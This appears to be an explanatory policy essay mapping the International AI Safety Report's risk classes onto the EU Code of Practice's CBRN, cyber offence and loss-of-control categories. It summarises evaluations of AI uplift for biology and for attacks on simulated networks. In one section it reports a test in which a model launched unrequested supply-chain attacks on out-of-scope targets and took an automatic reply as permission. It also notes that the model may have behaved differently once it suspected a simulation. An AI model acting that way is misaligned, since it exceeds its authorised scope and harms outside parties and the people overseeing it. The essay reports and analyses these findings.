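# Mapping the International AI Safety Report's Three Risk Classes onto the Four-Category List of Catastrophic AI Risks

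## The two lists, what each sorts by, and how to record a match

General-purpose AI can perform a wide variety of tasks, while narrow AI does one job, such as flagging suspicious card payments. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) also distinguishes models from systems. A model is the trained mathematical core, and a system is the product people use, which contains the model. For example, the ChatGPT app is a system that runs on the model GPT-4. A model counts as general-purpose if it can do, or be adapted to do, many different tasks, and so does any system that runs on it.

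Two documents from 2025 divide AI risks into lists that don't line up. The *International AI Safety Report*, published in January, has three classes: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July, names four categories that every developer who signs it must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Anyone who wants to apply the Report's evidence to duties under the Code has to work out which category, if any, it belongs to. The Report's pages on AI-assisted hacking seem to fit easily under cyber offence, but it isn't obvious that any of the four categories covers a chatbot that gives bad medical advice or a fall in the hiring of junior staff. Both documents also use the phrase "systemic risk", but with different meanings.

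### Where the Report comes from, and what force it has

At the first international AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the nations present agreed to support a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the work. An interim version came out in May 2024, and the first full edition (the 2025 Report) followed in January 2025, shortly before another summit in Paris.

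According to Bengio, 96 experts contributed to the International AI Safety Report, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN. The UK government provided operational support and left the content to the writers. The report draws on evidence published before 5 December 2024. Where the science was unsettled, it records the disagreement without trying to resolve it.

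The International AI Safety Report recommends no policies. Bengio describes its aim as "highly relevant for AI policy, but not in any way prescriptive". The class a product's risks fall in has no legal consequences for the company that makes it. The three classes are chapter headings that help readers find the evidence, and they can do that even if their boundaries are imprecise and some classifications look odd.

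The second edition (the 2026 Report) appeared in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It keeps the same three classes but narrows the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It again makes no policy recommendations.

### Where the Code comes from, and what force it has

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adopted in 2024. Article 55 puts extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". These companies must assess and mitigate their models' systemic risks, and the Code of Practice sets out a way to do so.

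Thirteen independent experts developed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The risk categories are in its Safety and Security chapter ("the Code" from here on), which has nine names on its title page. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues say the Code is meant to guide companies that want to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55, but that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

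The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as a voluntary tool, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have both confirmed that it is adequate for its purpose. A company may decline to sign and show compliance another way, but GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* points out that the Code also informs how the Commission judges those alternatives. The underlying duties are legally binding whether or not a company signs. They began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later for new models, but must wait until August 2027 for models already on the market. By the end of August 2026 the Office had sent its first formal requests for information, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory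 Powers* reports that some of them concern model safety and security.

The consequences of a mistake therefore depend on the direction of translation. Putting a risk in the wrong class of the Report misplaces a piece of evidence, while a company that wrongly decides a risk lies outside the Code's four categories may omit an assessment it committed to carry out.

The Report covers both models and systems, while the Code covers only models, although Samwald and colleagues want companies to consider the software and architecture around a model as far as is reasonably foreseeable. The two documents may also differ slightly on which models are "general-purpose". The Report counts AlphaFold-3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, because it can do many distinct tasks within one science. The AI Act's definition, reproduced in the online text of *Recital 111*, covers a model that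 "displays significant generality", and a model confined to molecules could fail that condition. This difference affects borderline cases in biological risk but hardly matters for chatbots.

### The three classes and their thirteen subsections

Bengio defines each class in a sentence or so and then fills it with subsections, one per risk.

| Class | What puts a risk there | Subsections of the 2025 Report |
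|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Someone uses AI to harm individuals, organisations or society | Harm to individuals through fake content; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks |
| Malfunctions | AI causes harm that its users did not intend | Reliability issues; bias; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Widespread deployment of AI has broad social or economic effects | Labour market risks; global AI R&D divide; market concentration and single points of failure; risks to the environment; risks to privacy; risks of copyright infringement |

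The three classes contain four, three and six risks respectively. Most of the titles are self-explanatory. The "global AI R&D divide" is the concentration of AI research and development in a few Western countries and China, which leaves much of the world dependent on them. "Single points of failure" refers to the risk that hospitals or banks all rely on a few AI systems and one of those systems breaks. The same chapter also covers open-weight models, whose central components anyone can download. The International AI Safety Report treats open release as a factor in many of the thirteen risks, rather than as a fourteenth risk.

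The International AI Safety Report sorts risks by how the harm comes about. If somebody means to do harm, the risk goes under malicious use. If nobody does, it goes under malfunctions when a particular system goes wrong, and under systemic risks when the harm comes from a great many people and firms using AI at the same time. A fraudster using a voice clone to empty a bank account is an example of malicious use. A chatbot that invents a drug dosage for a parent has malfunctioned. Job losses from employers across an economy automating clerical work are a systemic risk, because they can happen without any system failing or anyone intending harm.

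Some of the systemic risks also fit the other two classes. Privacy is listed as systemic, but Bengio's summary of it includes a system that leaks personal details from its training data, which would ordinarily count as a malfunction, and malicious actors who use AI to infer sensitive facts about a particular person, which is malicious use. Single points of failure are also listed as systemic, but the example given is a malfunction, a bug in one system that causes disruption everywhere at once. Because the title of a class doesn't always settle where an event belongs, anyone mapping one list onto the other has to read the subsections.

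### The four categories

The Code's list is in Appendix 1.4. Samwald and colleagues call its four entries "specified systemic risks", not "catastrophic" ones. "Catastrophic" is a convenient shorthand, but a reader who takes it literally will draw the categories too narrowly. The definitions use words such as "significantly", "large-scale" and "large populations", but they set no minimum number of deaths or financial loss. For example, distorting the beliefs of a few high-stakes decision-makers is enough to count as harmful manipulation, and it need not cause a catastrophe.

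CBRN covers risks from enabling chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. A model can make it much easier for malicious actors to get started, or make the resulting harm much worse, at any stage from the design of a weapon or material to its use. Cyber offence covers risks from enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also includes lower barriers and greater impact, with examples such as automated discovery of software vulnerabilities.

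Loss of control covers risks from humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition lists possible sources, including misalignment with human intent or values (the model pursues something other than what people want), deception, self-replication and power-seeking behaviour. Harmful manipulation covers risks from enabling the strategic distortion of what large populations or high-stakes decision-makers believe or do, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

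These are fields of danger: weapons and hazardous materials, computer networks, and human belief and behaviour. CBRN groups cases by the material involved, so the model's user may be a terrorist or a careless laboratory technician. Its definition includes "accidents", so nobody has to intend harm. Loss of control fits the pattern less well, because it describes a relation between people and a model, and the eventual damage could be of almost any kind. The difference shows in the wording, as three of the definitions open with "Risks from enabling" and the one for loss of control opens with "Risks from humans losing". So the Code's list isn't perfectly uniform either, and its way of sorting comes closest to the Report's in the entry for loss of control.

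Early in the process, under Measure 2.1 of the Code, a signatory identifies systemic risks in two ways. First, it lists the risks that its model could pose, working from five broad types of harm, and decides which of them are systemic. Second, the four categories of specified risk count as identified for every model that the Code covers, and the company then has to develop scenarios for them, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. A risk that matches none of the four categories may still be identified in the first way, so the company may still have duties under the Code for that risk.

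Some of the Report's risks also appear elsewhere in the Code under another description. Appendix 1.3 of the Code, which covers sources of systemic risk, lists "discriminatory bias" and "lack of performance reliability" among a model's propensities, meaning its tendencies to behave in certain ways. The Code therefore treats as possible sources of risk what the Report treats as risks in their own right. This difference is to be expected when one list sorts by how harm arises and the other by where the danger lies, because they will divide the same chain of causes at different points.

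### Both principles in one recital

A recital is a numbered explanatory paragraph at the front of an EU law. It helps people interpret the articles and imposes no duties of its own. The legislators explain what they mean by systemic risks in recital 110 of the AI Act, and the Code's drafters cite that recital in Appendix 1.4 as something they considered.

*Recital 110*, in the European Commission's online guide to the EU AI Act, lists the risks that "international approaches" have identified so far. It begins with "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which roughly matches how the International AI Safety Report sorts risks, by whether someone intended the harm or something went wrong. The same sentence then switches to sorting by field of danger: CBRN risks, offensive cyber capabilities, the effects of interaction and tool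 use (such as control over physical systems), models that copy themselves or train other models, bias and discrimination, and disinformation and harm to privacy. It ends with the possibility that one event sets off a chain reaction across a whole city or domain of activity.

The recital uses both principles without choosing between them, so a criminal who uses a model to break into a power station falls under both "intentional misuse" and "offensive cyber capabilities". This overlap is harmless in a reminder of what to worry about, but the list would not work as a set of separate categories. The recital's opening sentence adds a third principle, sorting by what is harmed: critical sectors, public health, democratic processes and economic security. The five broad types of harm in the Code's open-ended route are sorted the same way.

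The Code's four categories look like an edited selection from this recital. The CBRN definition repeats the point about lower barriers to entry, and the cyber definition repeats vulnerability discovery and operational use almost word for word. Loss of control combines the "issues of control" and the self-replicating models. Harmful manipulation is closest to the recital's disinformation, which is a narrower idea.

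The Code and the Report may also be alike because some of the same people worked on both. Bengio chaired the Report and one of the Code's working groups. Daniel Privitera was lead writer of the 2025 Report and vice-chair of Bengio's working group on the Code. Marietje Schaake was a senior adviser to both editions of the Report and chaired another of the Code's working groups. The European AI Office had a nominee, Juha Heikkilä, on the 2025 Report's advisory panel.

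Shared authorship doesn't prove that one list came from the other. The AI Act is older than the 2025 Report, and its recital 110 already mentioned CBRN, cyber and control. It is at least as plausible that both lists drew on a common source. The Report's mandate came from the Bletchley summit, and Bengio and colleagues note that the declaration issued after that summit singled out risks from misuse, issues of control and cybersecurity. The recital's review of international approaches begins in a similar way. Bengio and Privitera also knew the Report's three classes well and could have proposed them for the Code, but the list that came out of the drafting sorts by something else. Shared authorship therefore gives a translator no reason to assume that a word means the same thing in both documents.

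### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

Bengio introduces systemic risks as "beyond the risks directly posed by capabilities of individual models" and attributes them to widespread deployment. In the Report's sense, then, a systemic risk is a broad social or economic risk that results from the widespread use of AI, even if no single model is dangerous. For example, if a thousand firms each bought a modest writing assistant and hired one fewer junior writer, a generation of writers would have trouble finding a first job, even if every assistant passed every safety test.

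The AI Act defines systemic risk by the capabilities of the individual model. Under Article 3(65), which Samwald and colleagues reprint at the start of their appendix, a systemic risk is one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Recital 111 likewise says that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". The Code turns the definition into three essential characteristics. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, it must have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the companies that build on a model and the customers they sell to.

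The Report and the AI Act give "systemic risk" nearly opposite meanings with respect to where the danger comes from. The Report uses the term for risks that arise beyond the capabilities of individual models, whereas the Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to a model's high-impact capabilities. A model that could talk a novice through making a nerve agent therefore poses a systemic risk under the Act but a malicious-use risk in the Report. The risk from the thousand writing assistants is systemic in the Report but probably not under the Act, because modest assistants have no high-impact capabilities.

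The two senses of "systemic" overlap in places, because the Act's definition also mentions reach, and under recital 110 systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach. Suppose most hospitals in a country come to rely on one frontier model, and a flaw in it stops them all at once. Under the Report, this is a single point of failure and therefore systemic. It could well be systemic under Article 3(65) too, if the hospitals relied on the model for abilities that only the most advanced models have. If an older, weaker model would have done the job just as well, the risk may not meet the "specific to" condition. The text of the Act doesn't settle how strictly to read that condition.

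In a footnote to its introduction, the 2026 Report explains that it uses "systemic risks" to mean risks from widespread deployment across society and the economy, whereas the EU AI Act uses the term for general-purpose models that pose "risks of large-scale harm". This covers only half of the difference, because the quoted phrase, which isn't the wording of Article 3(65), leaves out the article's condition about capabilities. A reader relying on the footnote alone might conclude that the AI Act's term refers to the scale of the harm and the Report's to how widely AI is deployed. Mass unemployment would then qualify under both, but the capability condition puts that in doubt.

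None of the four categories under the Code's heading "specified systemic risks" corresponds to the Report's "systemic risks" class, although the similar names make it easy to match them by mistake. The subsections of the 2025 Report with titles closest to those of the four categories (biological and chemical attacks, cyber offence, manipulation of public opinion, loss of control) are all under malicious use or malfunctions.

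### Five match types and a test for them

A crosswalk is a table that states how each category of one list relates to each category of another. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) describe the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) method for making such tables in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*. They wrote it for cybersecurity and privacy documents but expect it to work for other subjects. They criticize many existing mappings for recording that two items are related but not how. NIST uses the term "concept crosswalk" only for tables of this kind. Such a table would be nearly useless for comparing the Report and the Code, since with a little effort one can relate almost any AI risk to any other.

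Scarfone and colleagues offer several richer styles, and one of them borrows from set theory. Think of a category as the set of all events that would belong to it. Any two such sets, A and B, stand in one of five relations. They are *equal* if they hold the same events, even if the wording differs. A is *contained in* B if everything in A is also in B and B has more besides, and in the mirror case A *contains* B. They *overlap* if they share some events and each also has events of its own. If they share nothing there is *no match*. (NIST's own terms are equal, subset of, superset of, intersects with, and no relationship.)

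Finding out which relation holds requires looking for events that fall in A but not in B, and for events that fall in B but not in A. The events may be real or invented, as long as they could happen. Whether an event falls in a category depends on the wording of the document that category comes from.

| An event in both? | An event in A only? | An event in B only? | Match type |
|---|---|---|---|
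| Yes | No | No | A equals B |
| Yes | No | Yes | A is contained in B |
| Yes | Yes | No | A contains B |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A overlaps B |
| No | Yes | Yes | No match |

Suppose one home insurer sorts claims by cause, into deliberate acts, breakdowns and bad weather, and another sorts them by kind, into fire, water and theft. "Deliberate acts" overlaps with "fire" because arson belongs to both, while a brick thrown through a window is only a deliberate act and a fire started by a faulty toaster is only a fire. "Theft" is contained in "deliberate acts" because every theft is deliberate, but some deliberate acts, such as throwing the brick, are not theft. "Theft" and "breakdowns" have no match. An "equal" match would need a third insurer that uses "stealing" for what the second calls "theft".

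The five verdicts aren't equally secure. "Overlaps" rests on three events that somebody has identified, and it stands unless someone shows that one of them was put in the wrong place. The other four rest at least partly on a failure to find an event. "A is contained in B," for example, means that nobody has yet thought of an event in A that falls outside B, and somebody may do so later. "Equal" is the easiest to overturn, because one event that falls in only one of the two categories is enough. AI keeps producing events that no drafter had in mind, so a careful crosswalk treats every "equal" and "contained in" as provisional.

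A mapper also has to decide whether to compare the wording of two items, their meaning, or the results of carrying them out. Scarfone and colleagues draw this distinction and show, with an example from NIST's own frameworks, that the choice can change the verdict. Two requirements are identical except that one has "users" where the other has "individuals" and the last few words are in a different order. They only overlap on wording, but they are equal on meaning if "users" and "individuals" refer to the same people in their respective documents. With the Report and the Code, the danger is that the wording matches but the meaning differs. Both use the titles "Cyber offence" and "loss of control", so the titles are equal on wording, but that is almost no evidence that the definitions cover the same events. The mapping therefore has to compare meaning, since nobody carries out the Report and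 there are no results to compare.

Matches can be judged at two levels of detail. Comparing the Report's three classes with the Code's four categories gives 12 pairs, and using the Report's thirteen subsections instead gives 52. The verdicts will often differ between levels. For example, "deliberate acts" overlaps "fire", but "arson", one level down, is contained in it. A crosswalk entry should therefore name its level. It should also name any word of degree it depends on. Whether a modest attack on a local council's computers falls under the Code's cyber category depends on "large-scale" and "sophisticated", and two reasonable people could place it differently without either misreading anything.

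Scarfone and colleagues recommend the set-theory style mainly for documents whose items are mostly the same or nested, with few partial overlaps. That caution applies here, because the insurance example suggests that partial overlaps will be common when one list sorts by cause and the other by kind. Overlaps are also the least informative entries, because they record that two items share something but not what they share. For this reason, the NIST method can automatically convert the other relations into a different style, but not overlaps. Recording the event that only A covers and the event that only B covers next to each "overlaps" would let the next reader see where the categories differ and argue about the events.

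## Mapping CBRN weapons and cyberattacks: mostly malicious use, with exceptions

Of the Code's four categories, CBRN and cyber offence look the easiest to map onto the Report's classes, because the 2025 Report has a subsection for each, "Biological and chemical attacks" and "Cyber offence", both under malicious use. Most of the events people fear in these two fields belong there, such as a terrorist growing a pathogen or a criminal gang shutting down a power grid. But the Code's CBRN category is much wider than the Report's subsection, and each cyber definition covers events that the other leaves out.

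### Eight kinds of CBRN event

Samwald and colleagues define the CBRN category to include both accidents and attacks. Each can involve chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards, which makes eight combinations. A radiological attack spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The title of the Report's subsection covers two of the eight combinations, and the table shows what the subsection's text adds.

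| Hazard | Attack | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | In the title | In the text: laboratory instructions that omit safety warnings |
| Biological | In the title | In the text: accidental release of a pathogen during testing |
| Radiological | In the text, as a lower risk | Absent |
| Nuclear | In the text, as a lower risk | In the text: errors by AI systems with authority over launches |

The text touches on seven of the eight but says very little about the five extra ones. It sets radiological and nuclear weapons aside because their materials are so hard to get that AI is less likely to widen access to these weapons. It also mentions that some experts worry about handing launch decisions to AI systems, and refers readers to the sections on reliability and loss of control, which both belong to malfunctions. A mistaken launch may not count as a nuclear "accident" in the Code's sense,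 since the weapon would work as designed and only the decision would be wrong. But the Code's definition also covers the "use" of weapons, which is a reason to include such a launch.

The title and the class definition should determine the match type, not passing mentions, because an accident mentioned in the chapter on malicious use is still an accident. This rule gives two of the eight combinations, or four on a generous count that includes radiological and nuclear attacks, since they fit the class and the text at least names them. Anyone collecting evidence should still read the whole subsection, because it contains some of the Report's evidence on laboratory accidents.

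A company that used the Report's title as its checklist would write scenarios for two combinations and skip six. The Code calls for "appropriate" scenarios, not one per combination, but a set with no accidents would be hard to defend because the definition mentions accidents.

### Accidents in legitimate research

Suppose a researcher at a vaccine laboratory asks a model to help her plan an experiment. The model leaves out a containment step, she follows the plan, and a pathogen escapes. Under the Code, this is a CBRN accident. In the Report, it belongs under malfunctions, as a reliability issue, together with chatbots that give wrong medical advice. It can't be malicious use, however many people fall ill, because nobody meant any harm.

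In a variant of this case, the model's plan is complete and correct, and it allows a small laboratory to attempt work that it would otherwise have left to specialists. A tired technician then spills a culture. The Code still covers this accident, since the model enabled the work that led to it. The Report's classes are harder to apply. Its introduction to malfunctions refers first to unintended harm, which fits, and then to harm due to the malfunctioning of AI, which doesn't, because the AI worked correctly. The reliability subsection extends to users who apply a system to tasks it is unsuited for, so it might cover a laboratory that trusted the model too much. If the trust was justified and the technician was simply tired, the accident doesn't clearly belong to any of the three classes.

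Some accidents do fit malicious use. For example, a would-be terrorist might prepare a toxic substance with a model's help, and it might leak in his flat before he can use it. He didn't intend that particular harm, but he was using AI to hurt people. Accidents fall outside the class when the people who cause them mean well.

Conversely, every biological or chemical attack in the Report's subsection falls within the Code's category, going by the wording of the definition. The definition's first sentence sets no minimum size, so even poisoning one person is a chemical attack. Two cases make this conclusion less certain.

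One borderline case is a poisoner who asks a chatbot about a common household substance and learns nothing he couldn't have found in a library. It is unclear whether the model "enabled" his attack. Under the Code's recitals, signatories should resolve doubts about Appendix 1 in good faith, considering the probability and severity of the harm and the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. That definition requires high-impact capabilities, which the chatbot didn't need to answer him. If his case falls outside the Code, the relation in the mapping changes from "contained in" to "overlaps".

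The other is an attacker who designs a toxin with a specialised biological model. The Report discusses such tools at length, but they may not count as general-purpose under the AI Act. This difference is in scope rather than category, so it belongs in a note beside the entry. The boundary between specialised and general-purpose models may not last. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published work in October 2026 on whether AI coding agents can re-create published biological tools from limited information. To the extent they can, users of a general-purpose model can also obtain the specialised tools.

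| Item in the Report | Event in both | Event only in the Report's item | Event only in CBRN | Match with CBRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical attacks | A terrorist grows a pathogen with a model's help | None, if "enabling" includes trivial help | A radiological attack; a researcher's accident | Contained in |
| Malicious use | The same terrorist | A fraud with a cloned voice | The researcher's accident | Overlaps |
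| Malfunctions | A faulty plan leads to the release of a pathogen | A biased hiring tool | The terrorist, if the model works as designed | Overlaps |

### What a trial with novices measured

The Report describes two ways AI could add to the danger of biological and chemical weapons. It could help novices make existing weapons, and it could help experts make worse ones, or the same ones with less effort. The Code's definition similarly includes lower barriers to entry and greater potential impact. Evidence about the dangers in one document is therefore usually relevant to the other, as long as the mapper keeps track of which of the two dangers it concerns.

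At the end of 2024, much of this evidence came from written work. Evaluators had preferred plans by OpenAI's o1 model to plans by people with a relevant PhD 72% of the time, but nobody had published a test of what novices could do in a laboratory with such help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe such a test in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly divided 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use only the internet.

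The participants worked by themselves for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together model producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They got safety training but no instruction in the tasks, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with LLMs did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The LLM group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. LLM users also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps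 the researchers tracked.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They did this after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance. They estimated that LLM access multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which ranges from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling.

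The trial can't rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without LLMs and 40% with them, but both were far lower. At the observed rates, the study had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks.

The trial found no *statistically* significant difference, but the Code's criterion is whether a model *significantly* lowers the barriers to entry, which depends on the size of the effect. The Code gives no numerical threshold. If 6.6% of unaided novices succeed, multiplying that rate by 1.4 adds between two and three successes per hundred people. One assessor could call this minor, while another could call it significant because so many people have access to a chatbot, and the Code's definition does not rule out either judgment.

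The trial also covers only a small part of the definition. It concerns biological attacks, which are one of the eight combinations. It mainly covers development, one of the stages the Code lists from design to use, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, so participants didn't have to acquire anything. It examines barriers for novices and doesn't show how much worse an expert's weapon might become. It wasn't designed to measure accidents, although inexperienced people following a model's instructions would be a natural group in which to study them.

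Two further points limit the trial's use in an assessment under the Code. First, Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because better models and tools have appeared since mid-2025. Second, under the Code, evaluators should get at least as much out of a model as the relevant attackers could. Four hours of training in using LLMs may be a fair match for a lone amateur but is a poor one for a patient, well-funded group, and 40% of the LLM users in this trial never uploaded an image to the model.

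### Cyber offence: one title, two sizes

The Report and the Code both use the title "Cyber offence", but their definitions differ in two ways. The first difference is the size of the attacks. The Report's subsection covers AI making attacks easier or faster for malicious actors at any level of skill, whether the target is a person, an organisation or a power grid. The Code's category covers "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks".

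On a strict reading of the Code's definition, an attack must be both large-scale and sophisticated, which excludes a crude scam email sent to ten million people and a sophisticated intrusion into one journalist's phone. The next sentence of the definition loosens this somewhat by including lower barriers to entry and "attack scaling", so a model that let amateurs carry out thousands of expert-level attacks would clearly count. But a teenager who breaks into a dentist's appointment system with a chatbot's help falls within the Report's subsection and almost certainly outside the Code's category. The CBRN definition doesn't limit "attacks" by scale or sophistication, perhaps because any attack of that kind seemed serious enough to include.

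The Report's subsection also discusses defenders at length, such as hospitals that can't afford AI-based protection and operators who take weeks to fix a known flaw. In the Code, this evidence belongs with the sources of systemic risk in Appendix 1.3, which include the offence-defence balance.

The second difference is that the Report's class requires a malicious actor. The Code's first sentence doesn't specify an attacker, and its second mentions malicious actors only as part of what the category "includes". The category could therefore cover an attack that no human wanted.

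### How far models get on simulated networks

AISI tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps to break into a company's network. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps in 2 of 10 attempts in the spring of 2026, becoming the second model to do so.

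That range was small and weakly defended, and its builders had planted a route for the attacker to find. AISI has since built harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. In results AISI released on 1 December 2026, two newer OpenAI models took control of the target part of the network with no human help. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that an unrelated fault didn't cut short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

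The success was also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

The result has many caveats, most of them AISI's own. No security team was watching the network or responding. The network was small, had no real users, and used none of the cloud services on which most organisations now depend. A setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, so the result is weak evidence about whether they could break in from outside. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards. This is less of a problem for an assessment under the Code, because under the Code evaluators should have the version of a model with the fewest safety measures, and the strength of the safeguards is tested separately.

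Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

These results are strong evidence for the "sophisticated" part of the Code's definition. Zero Energy required the models to work out and test their own ideas, which AISI hadn't seen on its earlier ranges. The results provide no direct evidence on "large-scale" attacks, since each run attacked one small network, or on attacks against critical infrastructure. The evidence on barriers to entry is mixed. A price of $168 is low, but AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, who in practice would first have to get past the safeguards.

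The results also show how quickly the Report's evidence has aged. The 2025 Report described the cyber risk as growing but limited, and found that models without guidance failed every challenge that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes. A translator can still use the Report's definition, which hasn't changed with the models, but its estimate of the danger would be outdated in an assessment of a late-2026 model.

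### Attacks that no user asked for

In September 2026, AISI published a test relevant to whether a person or the AI itself initiates an attack. In a series of earlier incidents, AI agents under test had attacked real targets that nobody had told them to attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a safe test for the same behaviour. AISI told the model only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation and used other language models to simulate the whole environment, so none of its actions were real. It also turned off the filters that would normally block attacks, to see what the model would attempt by itself.

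In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people then install. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack against targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

Vague instructions may have led GPT-6 Astra to misjudge its limits, but that seems to explain only part of its behaviour. It often asked for permission first, received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as a yes. It did so even in some cases where it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. And when AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, complete attacks on outside targets became occasional but didn't stop.

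The percentages are hard to interpret. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation, meaning that the model may have noticed that the environment was fake and behaved differently as a result. A completion rate also depends on both willingness to attack and the skill to finish, so GPT-5.5's zero may partly reflect lack of skill. OpenAI's own tests suggest the opposite about willingness. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and that it was flagged about half as often for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Both findings could be true, because ordinary coding work and a hacking exercise with the filters off are very different settings.

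The mapping doesn't depend on settling this, because it only requires that such an event could happen. A rate of 1% would have served as well as 29.2%. Suppose an agent did the same thing on the open internet and the tampered software reached thousands of companies. That would be a large and sophisticated cyberattack, so it appears to fit the Code's category. Under the Report, it would be a malfunction rather than malicious use, because no user intended it, and it may also be a step towards loss of control.

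| Item in the Report | Event in both | Event only in the Report's item | Event only in the Code's cyber offence | Match with cyber offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | A gang uses a model to shut down a power grid | The teenager and the dentist's computer | An agent's unrequested attack on widely used software | Overlaps |
| Malicious use | The same gang | A fraud with a cloned voice | The agent's attack | Overlaps |
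| Malfunctions | The agent's attack | A biased hiring tool | The gang, if the model works as designed | Overlaps |

All three entries depend on the agent's attack, and a lawyer could challenge its inclusion because of the word "enabling". Enabling an attack normally means helping someone else carry it out, and here the model carried it out itself. If the Code's category requires a separate attacker, every large and sophisticated attack in it might involve a malicious user. The Report's cyber subsection would then contain the Code's category, and malfunctions would not match it.

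The wider reading seems better. The recitals call for an interpretation that serves the purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and Appendix 1.3 lists autonomous operation and "lawlessness" among the possible sources of such risk. OpenAI's *path to astra* names malicious users and unauthorised action by the model as two pathways to severe cyber harm, and the company's safeguards have to cover both. One company's practice under its own framework can't settle what the Code means, but it does show that a developer sorting risks by field of danger has a use for a cyber category that includes both pathways.

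Even on the narrow reading there may be an exception. The Report's subsection on reliability cites a 2022 study in which programmers who used AI wrote code with more security holes and didn't notice. If a popular coding model put the same hole into thousands of products, criminals could break into all of them without using AI themselves. The model would then have enabled a large-scale attack, though the people using it meant no harm. This case is weaker than the agent's attack, because a tendency to write insecure code is hardly a "high-impact capability" as the AI Act uses the term. "Overlaps" is therefore the right entry for all three pairs, with a note beside it that a different reading of "enabling" could change them.

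## Mapping loss of control: filed as a malfunction, but wider than one

The 2025 Report and the Code both use the title "loss of control", and the Report puts it under malfunctions. But their definitions differ on how much control people must lose for the term to apply, and the Report's subsection includes events that are hard to call malfunctions.

### How much control people have to lose

The 2025 Report defines loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". It defines control as the ability to oversee a system and adjust or halt it if it acts in unwanted ways. A scenario therefore counts as loss of control only if nobody can correct or stop the system and nobody can see how to recover that ability.

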